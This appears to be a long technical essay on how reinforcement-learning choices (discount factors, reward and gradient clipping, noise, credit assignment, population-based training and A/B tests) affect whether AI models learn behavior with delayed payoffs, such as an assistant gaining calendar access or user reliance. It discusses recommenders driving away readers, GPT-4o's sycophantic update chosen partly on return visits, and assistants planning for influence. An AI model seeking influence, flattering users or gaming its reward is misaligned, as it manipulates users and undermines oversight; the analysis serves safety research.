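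They trained a small Gemma model with PPO and compared its answers with those of the model they started from. After adjusting for length, the model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, and the one trained with the sigmoid won 70.8%. The model trained on scores clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean won none, perhaps because the limits rose as the model learned to get higher scores. In another test, a fixed ceiling reduced the exploitation.

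Both the sigmoid and a fixed ceiling change the objective, which improved the results here because the original objective was faulty. They affect slow-payoff behavior in much the same way as clipping in Atari. Early preparation gets most of the extra credit when it makes many answers slightly better, and little when it makes one final answer exceptionally good.

Some bounds apply only to penalties. *LongR* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents with a reward that can't exceed 1 but can be extremely negative. Setting a minimum of −1 raised the score on a test of long-document understanding from 36.2 to 37.0. A minimum like this leaves late payoffs unchanged and can understate a large early penalty.

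### Limits on each update

PPO and GRPO also use a kind of clipping that leaves rewards alone. They often update the policy several times on one batch of attempts, and *ratio clipping* limits how far those updates push the probability of an action. Let ρ be the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch. The method maximizes

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â)

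where Â is the estimated advantage and ε is often between 0.1 and 0.3, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the advantage is positive, the sample stops affecting the policy once ρ exceeds 1+ε. If it is negative, this happens once ρ falls below 1−ε. The limit is not strict, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't bound the change in the parameters.

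The advantage estimate Â already includes any late reward, so ratio clipping doesn't reduce that reward's weight relative to an early one. Clipping mainly slows the learning of rare actions, whether they pay off immediately or late. If each batch can multiply an action's probability by at most 1.2, raising it from 1% to 50% takes at least 22 batches. With a limit of 1.3, it takes at least 15.

Ratio clipping can also have the side effect of making a model's outputs less varied. Chen and colleagues found this when they trained models on random rewards, even though clipping gave the models no useful information about which answers were right. A model with less varied outputs tries unusual actions less often, so it may stop taking a slow-payoff action before learning that it is worthwhile.

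Ratio clipping can even reverse what the model learns if updates are large enough to reach the limit every time. In the earlier example, the rare action always incurs a penalty of 0.1 and earns a reward of 1.0 one time in five. With ε = 0.2, four unsuccessful attempts each multiply its probability by 0.8, and one success multiplies it by 1.2. The probability falls by about half, even though the action is worth taking. With smaller updates, the ratio stays within the limits, so the size of the reward affects the update as it should.

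*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) replaces ratio clipping, which limits updates, with a smooth penalty for changing the policy too much. This method matched clipping on reasoning benchmarks and kept training stable for longer.

*Gradient-norm clipping* limits the length of the whole update. If the gradient g is longer than a limit c, the training system multiplies g by c/‖g‖, which shortens it without changing its direction. Within a batch, this shrinks the credit for every action by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the weight of late payoffs relative to early ones.

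Gradient clipping can work against rare, large payoffs when the payoff and the penalties fall in different batches. Suppose 19 batches each push the policy away from an action with a strength of 1, and a twentieth contains the action's payoff and pushes toward it with a strength of 30. Without clipping, the total is 30 − 19 = 11, which favors the action. A limit of 10 on each batch changes the total to 10 − 19 = −9, so training discourages the action. Larger batches make this less likely because they average penalties and payoffs together before the limit applies. Many small payoffs are also less likely than a single large one to produce a gradient that exceeds the limit.

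## Why noise favors short horizons, and what more data changes

Suppose a developer removed every training choice that weakens credit for late rewards, and so used γ = 1, observed rewards instead of a critic's predictions, no reward clipping, and episodes long enough to include the payoff. The action in the running example, which gives a reward of −0.1 now and +1.0 after 100 steps, would then get its true credit of +0.9 on average. The agent might still fail to learn it, because each return would also include the effects of random events during those 100 steps.

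### How many attempts a late benefit needs

Let each step's reward vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, independently of the other steps. Variances of independent quantities add up, so a sum of D rewards has a variance of Dσ² and a standard deviation of σ√D. Averaging over n attempts divides that standard deviation by √n. A late benefit of size b therefore reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, when

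n = 4σ²D/b²

The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the delay and quadruples when the benefit is halved. With σ = 1, D = 100 and b = 1, the developer needs 400 attempts. This is roughly how much experience must accumulate before the useful part of the updates outweighs the random part, although training itself applies no such threshold.

The formula assumes a perfect baseline and counts only attempts that include the action. If the agent takes the action in one of every ten attempts, it needs 4,000 attempts in all. The formula also assumes that the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next. If some customers give low ratings every time and the baseline doesn't account for this, the standard deviation can grow in proportion to D instead of √D.

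Discounting changes both sides of the comparison. The late benefit shrinks to bγ^D, and the variance of the noise falls to σ²(1−γ^(2D))/(1−γ²). If the episode continues after the payoff, its full length replaces D in the variance. The table gives the attempts needed to detect the late benefit of 1.0:

| γ | Late benefit after discounting | Noise over 100 steps (standard deviation) | Attempts, 100-step episode | Attempts, 1,000-step episode |
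|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 9.5 | 440 | 2,100 |
| 0.995 | 0.606 | 8.0 | 690 | 1,100 |
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 6.6 | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 3.2 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

In the 100-step episode, a discount factor of 0.99 removes about a third of the noise but almost two thirds of the benefit. The noise comes from every step, including early ones that discounting barely affects, while the benefit comes at the end. Discounting therefore makes the benefit harder to detect, even though it reduces the noise.

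In the longer episode, by contrast, the 900 steps after the payoff add only noise, and discounting removes most of it. In a task with no end, the best discount factor for detecting a reward at delay D satisfies γ² = D/(D+1), which gives an effective horizon of about twice the delay. A developer who knows roughly when a payoff will arrive can therefore use discounting to detect it sooner. Setting the horizon much too short hurts detection far more than setting it somewhat too long.

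These counts leave out the immediate penalty of 0.1, which discounting does not shrink. The sign of the update depends on the net effect, and detecting that effect in the 100-step episode takes about 490 attempts at γ = 1 and 2,500 at γ = 0.99.

A single score at the end of an attempt limits the noise in the return. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software-engineering setup where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the only reward is pass or fail, the variance of the return can't exceed 1/4, however long the attempt is. If an early step raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, it would then take at most about 100 attempts for that effect to reach two standard errors. The noise grows with D again when a developer adds up many separate rewards, as a company would if it credited an assistant's first week of work with every rating over the following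 two months.

### Short horizons as protection against overfitting

The attempts in the table concern one action. An agent choosing among many plans also risks picking a bad one, because some bad plans will look good by chance when data is scarce. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a shorter horizon reduces this risk by reducing the number of plans that can rank first.

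The analysis uses two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the goal's definition and determines how good a policy really is. The developer chooses the other, γ, for planning. The agent estimates how the environment works from n samples of each action in each state, then uses γ to compute the best policy for that estimated environment.

At γ = 0, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so if the rewards are known and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on which states the actions lead to. With 10 states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and for γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of them can be optimal. Having more candidate policies gives the agent more chances to fit noise in the data.

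With probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by planning this way is at most

R_max(γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R_max/(1−γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π_γ|/δ)/(2n))

where R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from ignoring late rewards, and it vanishes when γ = γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the estimated environment. It grows with γ and shrinks as 1/√n.

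For γ_eval = 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from zero to 90R_max and reduces the factor in front of the square root from 20,000R_max to 200R_max. No policy can lose more than 100R_max in this setting, so the bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. But it explains why the best γ is an intermediate value and moves toward γ_eval as data accumulates.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and two actions. They varied the data from 5 to 50 trajectories of 10 steps each and evaluated every policy at γ_eval = 0.99. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost every environment, but its average never went above about 0.65. These environments probably favor short horizons, because each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states and its effects fade quickly. Ignoring the future would lose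 more reward in an environment where an action brings lasting access to rewards.

The same pattern appeared in a planning task where computation, rather than recorded data, was limited. The agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of trajectories. An intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

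In another test, the researchers chose γ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking the result on the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data, whereas no single fixed value did well at all of them. A developer who tunes γ this way would lengthen the horizon as data grows, without deciding to reward long-term behavior.

### A penalty on high predictions

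Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the protective effect in terms of the critic. They study critics that bootstrap after every step. Lowering the discount factor from γ_e to γ produces exactly the same sequence of critics as keeping γ_e and adding a penalty of λV(s)² to the training loss, where

λ = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ)

The equivalence also requires multiplying the rewards by γ_e/γ and the learning rate by γ/γ_e. The penalty pulls every prediction toward zero, so a few lucky rewards have less effect on the critic. It also lowers correct predictions of late rewards, such as a high value for a state where the agent has gained useful access.

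Penalties of this kind are common in machine learning, usually applied to a network's weights. When the critic stores a separate number for each state and the data covers all states equally, a penalty on squared weights is a penalty on squared predictions. The formula can then be used in reverse, to find the discount equivalent to a given penalty. Starting from γ_e = 1, a penalty of 0.05V² has the same effect as discounting at 1/(1 + 2 × 0.05), or about 0.91, an effective horizon of 11 steps. A developer could therefore shorten the horizon without changing γ. The equivalence isn't exact for neural networks, where Amit and colleagues report that the two methods sometimes perform differently.

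The experiments used small grid worlds and varied the amount of data, how evenly it covered the states, and how quickly the agent moved between different parts of the environment. A lower γ helped most when data was scarce and evenly spread and the agent moved slowly. Slow movement matters for influence because, when access or reliance persists for a long time, a short record contains only a few distinct situations. A small dataset is therefore especially misleading when early actions have lasting effects.

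### Learning from a fixed set of records

A company that learns from old customer records can't try a new action to see what happens. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound for this situation with the same two competing terms. The loss from ignoring late rewards is identical to the one in the earlier bound. The loss from limited data is proportional to

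√(c/N)/(1−γ)²

leaving out constants and slowly changing factors. N is the number of records, and c measures how poorly they cover what the best policy would do. More records favor a higher γ only if they cover the relevant behavior. In the office example, a million records of assistants that never did preparatory work in the first week contain no evidence about its benefits.

Hu and colleagues also show that planning with a lower discount factor, (1−ε)γ, is equivalent to planning with γ while assuming that each step has a probability ε of leading to the worst possible state. At ε = 0.05, a plan has only a 0.6% chance of lasting 100 steps without this happening, so reward that arrives that late counts for almost nothing.

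Their guarantee for this approach sets ε in proportion to 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors. To see what that implies, suppose ε = 0.05 suits the present data and the goal's own discount factor is close enough to 1 to ignore. With 100 times as much data, ε would fall to about 0.005:

| Data | γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Break-even delay (steps) | Expected credit in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
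| Present amount | 0.95 | 20 | 45 | −0.09 |
| 100 times as much | 0.995 | 200 | 459 | +0.51 |

The same developer, following the same rule, would train against the action at first and reinforce it later.

More data doesn't always remove the reason for discounting. In experiments on small environments and on D4RL, a standard set of offline learning datasets, Hu and colleagues found that a lower γ could help even with large datasets when the algorithm had no other protection against overconfident predictions. With such protection, a lower γ helped mainly when data was scarce or had poor coverage.

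Some records can't show how an action affects reward, no matter how many are collected. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden factor determines which action the agent takes. The action raises the expected reward by half in one possible world and lowers it by half in another, but both worlds produce the same records. Similarly, if assistants did early preparation only for customers who were already enthusiastic, ratings alone couldn't separate the effect of the preparation from that of the enthusiasm. An agent that varies its own actions during training avoids this problem.

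The best horizon therefore depends partly on how easy it is to collect attempts. In the simulated AppWorld tasks, where attempts are easy to collect and automatic checks score them, Ma and colleagues got their best results at γ = 1. Ratings from live users are noisier and slower to collect, which favors a shorter horizon until enough ratings accumulate.

### Carrying credit past the noise

The 400 attempts in the running example assume that the training system adds up all 100 rewards. If it used only the reward at step 100, the one the action affects, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1, and four attempts would be enough to detect the benefit. Even if the relevant step were unknown, testing each of the 100 steps separately would take only 12 attempts, at a stricter threshold of about 3.5 standard errors. Most of the 400 attempts are needed because the sum mixes the reward the action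 affects with the other 99.

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) uses tasks built to separate the effect of delay from the effect of noise. In one, an agent in a simulated building first has to look for a colored square, and finding it brings no immediate reward. The agent then spends 30 seconds, about 450 steps, collecting apples. Finally, it earns 10 points if it picks the matching color from four squares.

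When the apples were worth nothing, agents with a memory and a discount factor close to 1 learned to look for the square. All the standard agents failed when each apple was worth five points, which gave rewards in the middle phase a variance of 630, or a standard deviation of about 25. The delay was the same in both versions, so the noise caused the failure. In a related task, an agent had to pick up a key before collecting apples and use it afterward to open a door. Agents trained at γ = 1 succeeded when the apple rewards varied little and got steadily worse as the variation increased.

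Temporal Value Transport, the method that solved both tasks, uses the agent's memory to assign credit. To predict its reward at the door, the agent learns to retrieve the memory of whether it picked up the key. When a retrieval is strong enough, the training system adds an amount to the reward at each remembered step. It calculates this amount, without using the apple rewards, by multiplying the value predicted at the moment of retrieval by 0.9 and by the strength of attention to that step.

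With this method, agents learned to look for the square and fetch the key while still using γ = 0.96 for ordinary rewards, a setting that normally gives a reward 450 steps away a weight of about one in a hundred million. In the key task, the variance of the returns used in the first phase was almost 100 times lower than that of the full undiscounted returns. The agent still had to pick up the key by accident a few times before it could learn the connection between the key and the later reward. The method can also assign credit incorrectly, and on one of a set of ordinary tasks, the agent did slightly worse with it than without it.

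RUDDER (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) redistributes an episode's reward across its steps. A recurrent network processes a completed episode and predicts the final return after every step. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the predicted return rises from 5.0 to 5.9 when the agent takes an action, the action gets +0.9 immediately. A correction at the end keeps the episode's total reward unchanged, so the best policy stays the same even if the network's predictions are imperfect.

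One of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' test tasks closely resembles slow-payoff behavior. The right first two moves bring a reward of −50 at step 2 and +150 at step 20, while any other opening brings +50 at step 2 and nothing later. The late reward justifies the early loss only if 150γ¹⁸ exceeds 100, which requires γ above about 0.978. The experiment used γ = 1, so discounting wasn't the obstacle, but the standard methods still took far longer than RUDDER to credit the opening moves with the late reward. In another task, the final reward depended on both the first choice and many later random events. RUDDER again learned faster than averaging whole returns, and its lead grew with the delay.

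The results on 52 Atari games were less dramatic. RUDDER learned faster than PPO on 32 games and slower on 20, and finished with a higher score on 29. The largest improvements came in four games that the researchers chose for their delayed rewards. The extra network takes time to train, very long sequences cause problems, and errors in the network's predictions can create misleading rewards.

Newer methods try to identify the important steps with less data. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tested one on a task where an agent decides whether to repair a watch and learns the result 50 steps later. The method checks statistically which variables the agent's actions affect, then ignores random variation in the others. Over 20 runs, it took an average of 1,532 episodes to choose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. The task had only one decision that mattered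 and five variables to check.

Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, replace the statistical search with a language model's general knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a record of the episode and names the earlier events that best explain the outcome. The training system divides the reward among those events and can repeat the process for each of them without changing the total. The researchers tested this in Crafter, a survival game in which players need wood before they can make tools. When they moved all the rewards to the end of the episode, ordinary PPO learned almost nothing. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the new method did about twice as well as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model, but the two were close at 150 steps.

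Performance on a simulated movie recommender fell when the researchers hid the film titles from the language model. The method evidently needs less data because it uses the model's prior knowledge, so it may work less well where that knowledge is limited. In an office, a model could easily guess that calendar access in week one led to better scheduling in week seven, if both appear in the same record.

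Dividing credit within a single chain of reasoning has produced only small gains so far. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) divides the final score among segments of a model's reasoning according to how much each segment raises the probability of the reference answer and solution. Compared with GRPO, this raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 85.0% to 90.8% but lowered it on the 2025 problems from 60.0% to 58.3%. Training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computing.

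Giving each step its own credit can also reintroduce noise. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that, with few attempts, training over-rewards rare actions that happened to precede a success. Its remedy is to shrink credit that rests on little evidence, which raised success rates by 5.2 and 7.3 percentage points on two sets of simulated tasks. This correction would also reduce the credit for an influence-seeking action tried only once or twice, but that credit would return as evidence accumulated.

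### How much of the suppression is due to noise

In the 100-step episode, the net effect of the action, including its cost, shows what each discount factor adds to the difficulty that noise already creates:

| γ | Expected credit | Attempts to reach two standard errors | Eventual effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.90 | 490 | Reinforces the action |
| 0.99 | +0.27 | 2,500 | Reinforces the action |
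| 0.95 | −0.09 | 4,600 | Discourages the action |
| 0 | −0.10 | 400 | Discourages the action |

With 200 attempts, none of these settings gives a reliable answer, and noise is enough to explain a failure to learn the action. With 1,000 attempts, the effect is clear at γ = 1 but not at γ = 0.99, so the discount factor explains why it takes longer to detect at 0.99. At γ = 0.95 or 0, the discount factor alone determines the eventual result, and more data only makes the wrong answer more certain. Ending the episode before the payoff has the same effect.

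Noise slows the suppression too. At γ = 0.95, training takes 4,600 attempts to detect a net loss of about 0.09, because the returns still include noise from later steps. At γ = 0, the noise comes from a single step, and training takes 400 attempts, slightly fewer than undiscounted training takes to detect a net gain nine times as large. In this example, discounting suppresses the action faster than undiscounted training reinforces it only if γ is below about 0.43, an effective horizon of less than two steps.

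## How delayed payoffs are reinforced despite a short horizon

At γ = 0, training discourages the action in the running example unless the update includes a forecast of later rewards, such as a critic's prediction or a rater's guess about long-term results. But developers also shape a model by comparing several versions and keeping the one that performs best. If they measure performance weeks after the action, the late reward affects which version they keep, whatever γ was during training.

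### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change their own future inputs and demonstrated this effect in small simulations. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy score by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, though its developer probably wants only the first.

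They distinguish three things that people tend to confuse. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to perform the behavior more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behavior.

A recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. Training on the next click alone can hide this incentive. Selecting among recommenders by their accuracy over a longer period can reveal it, because the more accurate ones may be those that lost the readers who were hard to predict. A recommender might still not drive readers away, perhaps because the behavior is hard to learn or because improving its predictions raises accuracy more than losing those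 readers would.

In the office example, the higher ratings in week seven exist however short the episode is. A short episode hides the incentive but doesn't remove it, so a later change elsewhere in the pipeline could reveal it even if the reward and γ stayed the same. A hidden incentive is also hard to distinguish from a revealed one that the model hasn't yet learned to pursue. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

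### A game where cooperation pays one step later

In their main test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The credit for cooperating is −0.5 + γ, so training should discourage it at any γ below 0.5. The researchers used γ = 0 and counted cooperation as a failure, since it meant that a supposedly short-sighted learner was acting for a later reward.

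Learners trained with REINFORCE alone almost always passed the test by learning to defect. The researchers then added *population-based training* (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, PBT replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changes the learning rates. The copies include the policy's parameters, so PBT selects directly among behaviors. It ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of each interval.

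With this outer loop, large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward and γ were unchanged. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation was more common in the larger ones, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner by chance. It was also more common with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

A second test used prediction instead of reward. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training settled near zero, while PBT often produced the less accurate prediction that made later ones easier.

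### Why selection favored cooperation

Delayed payoffs are reinforced partly because the outer loop covers more time than the inner one. A learner that has cooperated throughout an interval earns 0 on its last step, while one that has defected throughout earns −0.5. Selection therefore favors the cooperator even though each gradient update pushes toward defection. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

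But PBT also produced cooperation at T = 1, when it used only a single step's reward. The likely cause is that past and present actions are correlated. A learner whose policy is to cooperate now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its present reward tends to be higher.

Suppose five learners are all cooperating and earning 0, and one switches to defecting. It earns +0.5, so PBT replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next step the copy also earns +0.5, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5. One step later both defectors earn −0.5 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so PBT starts replacing defectors with cooperators. Each learner gains from defecting for only one step, which isn't long enough for defection to take over.

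Correlation can have this effect without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning with γ = 0, which here averages the immediate reward from each action. The agent usually takes the action with the higher average and picks at random 10% of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so most defections follow a defection and earn −0.5, while most cooperative moves follow a cooperative move and earn 0. This can keep the two averages about equal. In three of the five runs that the paper highlights, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

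This result is fragile because it depends on a special starting point. Over 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, but only after the researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set its previous action to "cooperate". Cooperation from that start could last at least 50,000 steps, but without it every agent learned to defect.

The Q-learning result has little direct bearing on language models because developers mostly train them with policy gradients, where rewards inherited from earlier actions average out. The correlation could matter more if a company pooled conversations from several versions of an assistant and trained a new model to imitate the best-rated conversations. A version that prepares early would earn better ratings later, and its later conversations would also contain more early preparation. The new model would then learn this habit along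 with whatever earned the ratings. This follows from how the game works, but none of these experiments tested it.

### The news recommender and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, which competes with the cooperator for survival. In both simple tests, this brought the unwanted behavior close to the level of ordinary training, although small populations with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also ensured that no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

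It did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and they came back more often if the top article interested them. Each recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. PBT ran 20 of them side by side and selected the most accurate every ten steps.

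PBT raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the readership and the readers' interests faster, and it changed those interests more in total. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the extra change. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with PBT had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it, but below 60% the PBT recommenders had changed their readers less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

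The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so it doesn't show how much real recommenders change their readers. The pattern also depended on some settings, including having the readership change faster than readers' interests. Context swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no PBT, and with PBT it made no significant difference to how much readers changed. The copies of the service grew different over time, so a recommender that moved to a new copy had to make different predictions for the readers there. Offices differ in the same way, which is a reason to doubt that context swapping would work for assistants.

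### A/B tests as an outer loop

Companies run a slower version of this process when they compare candidate models in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Choosing a checkpoint or reward setting by its effect on retention or revenue is also an outer loop. Its horizon depends on how long the company measures that effect, not on γ.

Suppose one version of the office assistant does the early preparation and another doesn't. The preparation lowers the total score by 0.2 in the first week and raises it by 0.1 a week from week seven onward. Over a two-week test, the version that prepares scores 0.2 lower, so a company choosing by total score would reject it. Over a ten-week test, it scores 0.2 higher and would be chosen, even if every update inside both versions used γ = 0. A company that compared only the final week's scores, as PBT did in the game, would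 choose it in any test lasting at least seven weeks.

Whether a version benefits from its own preparation also depends on how the company assigns versions. If each customer keeps one version throughout the test, that version gets the benefit. If the company picks a version at random for each conversation, calendar access gained by one version helps all the others, and the test works much like context swapping. Asking users to choose between two answers side by side has a similar effect, because both answers benefit equally from any existing reliance.

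Noise is a smaller problem here than in training. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 and the net benefit is 0.9, about 1,000 customers per version are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. A popular product easily has that many customers, but the test still has to last until the payoff arrives.

### How OpenAI chose a version of ChatGPT

The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more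 likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and did too much to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and by that Sunday the company had decided to go back to the previous version, GG.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms the main points. The company's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It launched the update because of positive signals from test users, despite some expert testers' doubts. The document doesn't specifically mention daily return visits, so that detail comes from the employees' accounts.

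The case shows a company using return visits to help choose a model, which is an outer loop with a horizon longer than one conversation. It is weaker evidence that such a loop rewards short-term sacrifice, because users liked HH's answers right away and HH might have been chosen on immediate ratings alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI also traced the flattery to several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On that account, gradient updates produced the behavior and the A/B test failed to stop it.

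OpenAI promised to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good, but return visits remained a goal. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo that October that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

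GPT-4o's later history comes closer to influence with a late payoff. Devoted users once saved the model from removal (Fortune, 2026), so attachment formed over months of conversations helped keep it in service. But OpenAI later announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Keeping an old model available also doesn't pass its behavior on to later models unless the developer reuses its parameters, data or training recipe.

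### How much a few choices can change

Selection among versions can only pick from what the developers have produced. If a fraction p of candidates would show some behavior, the chance that at least one of k candidates shows it is 1 − (1−p)^k. This is also the most that a single choice can raise the chance of releasing a model with that behavior:

| Share of candidates with the behavior | 2 candidates | 5 candidates | 20 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
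|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 63% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 18% | over 99% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

Choosing among five versions of an assistant can easily favor a slightly clingier one, because ordinary differences between training runs will make some clingier than others. None of the five is likely to have a rare, elaborate plan for gaining influence.

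Repeated selection would help, but product teams don't select often. In a PBT population of 1,000, a single cooperator that always ranked in the top 20% could double its numbers each round until it filled that group, and its copies would take over the whole population in about 12 rounds. OpenAI counted five major GPT-4o updates in roughly a year. At that pace, 12 rounds would take more than two years, and each round would compare a handful of candidates instead of a thousand. OpenAI also says it often tests many smaller training changes separately before combining them, so selection happens more often than the count of major updates, but it doesn't say whether those tests measure return visits.

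Gradient updates use far more comparisons. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that GPT-4o learned from head-to-head preferences that ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. A million comparisons carry up to a million bits, though much of that is noise or repetition, while five choices among five versions carry at most about 12 bits.

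The Price equation from evolutionary biology puts both kinds of selection on one scale. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for reinforcement learning. For any trait visible in a model's output, the change in its average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures the trait in each output and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. The same formula covers a choice among k versions if the winner gets a weight of k and the others get zero. Suppose five versions flatter users in 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% of their answers, and the company keeps the last. Flattery rises by 4 percentage points from the average of 14%, and one round can't take it above 18%.

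Gradient training can change a model's behavior much more because every update uses new outputs from the changed model. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in each prompt, rewarding only correct answers. Each run had 100 updates and 12,800 responses. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate evaluation.

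This also lets slow-payoff behavior spread without any credit for its late payoff. The covariance includes traits that the reward doesn't target but that happen to accompany high-reward answers, such as warmth that also builds reliance. OpenAI's return to GG was somewhat similar, but involved whole versions rather than individual answers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. The company kept GG as the fallback because an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

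Behavior that lowers immediate reward gets no such help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models reinforcement learning with an equation in which a behavior's change per batch is proportional to how common it is times its average advantage. The report fits one learning constant to a single run and compares the equation's predictions with the results of 318 runs. With the same constant and measurements taken before training, the equation also predicted whether different rewards would amplify or suppress a misbehavior. By this equation, gradient updates at γ = 0 steadily suppress behavior that sacrifices early reward, and a few version choices a year would have to outweigh all of those updates.

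However, the number of choices understates the outer loop's effect when a choice is about how to train. If a company adopts a reward because it improved retention in an A/B test, that one decision sets the direction of every later update. OpenAI's new reward based on user ratings was a change of this kind. A company could also choose γ itself by long-term retention, and the outer loop would then lengthen the inner loop's horizon, much as cross-validation did in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Version choice seems more likely to promote influence-seeking in this way than by directly selecting models that already seek influence.

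### Reasoning about later consequences

A model that can reason about the future can plan for it without having been rewarded for delayed payoffs. An office assistant in its first week with its first customer could work out that calendar access will be useful in week seven and ask for it right away. Training then affects only whether the model keeps behaving this way.

A short horizon may not remove slow-payoff behavior quickly, because training changes rare actions slowly. If the behavior doesn't reduce reward within the episode, training doesn't discourage it at all. Long tasks with γ = 1 may also strengthen planning in general, because planning increases reward before the task ends, and the same skill can be applied to consequences after the episode.

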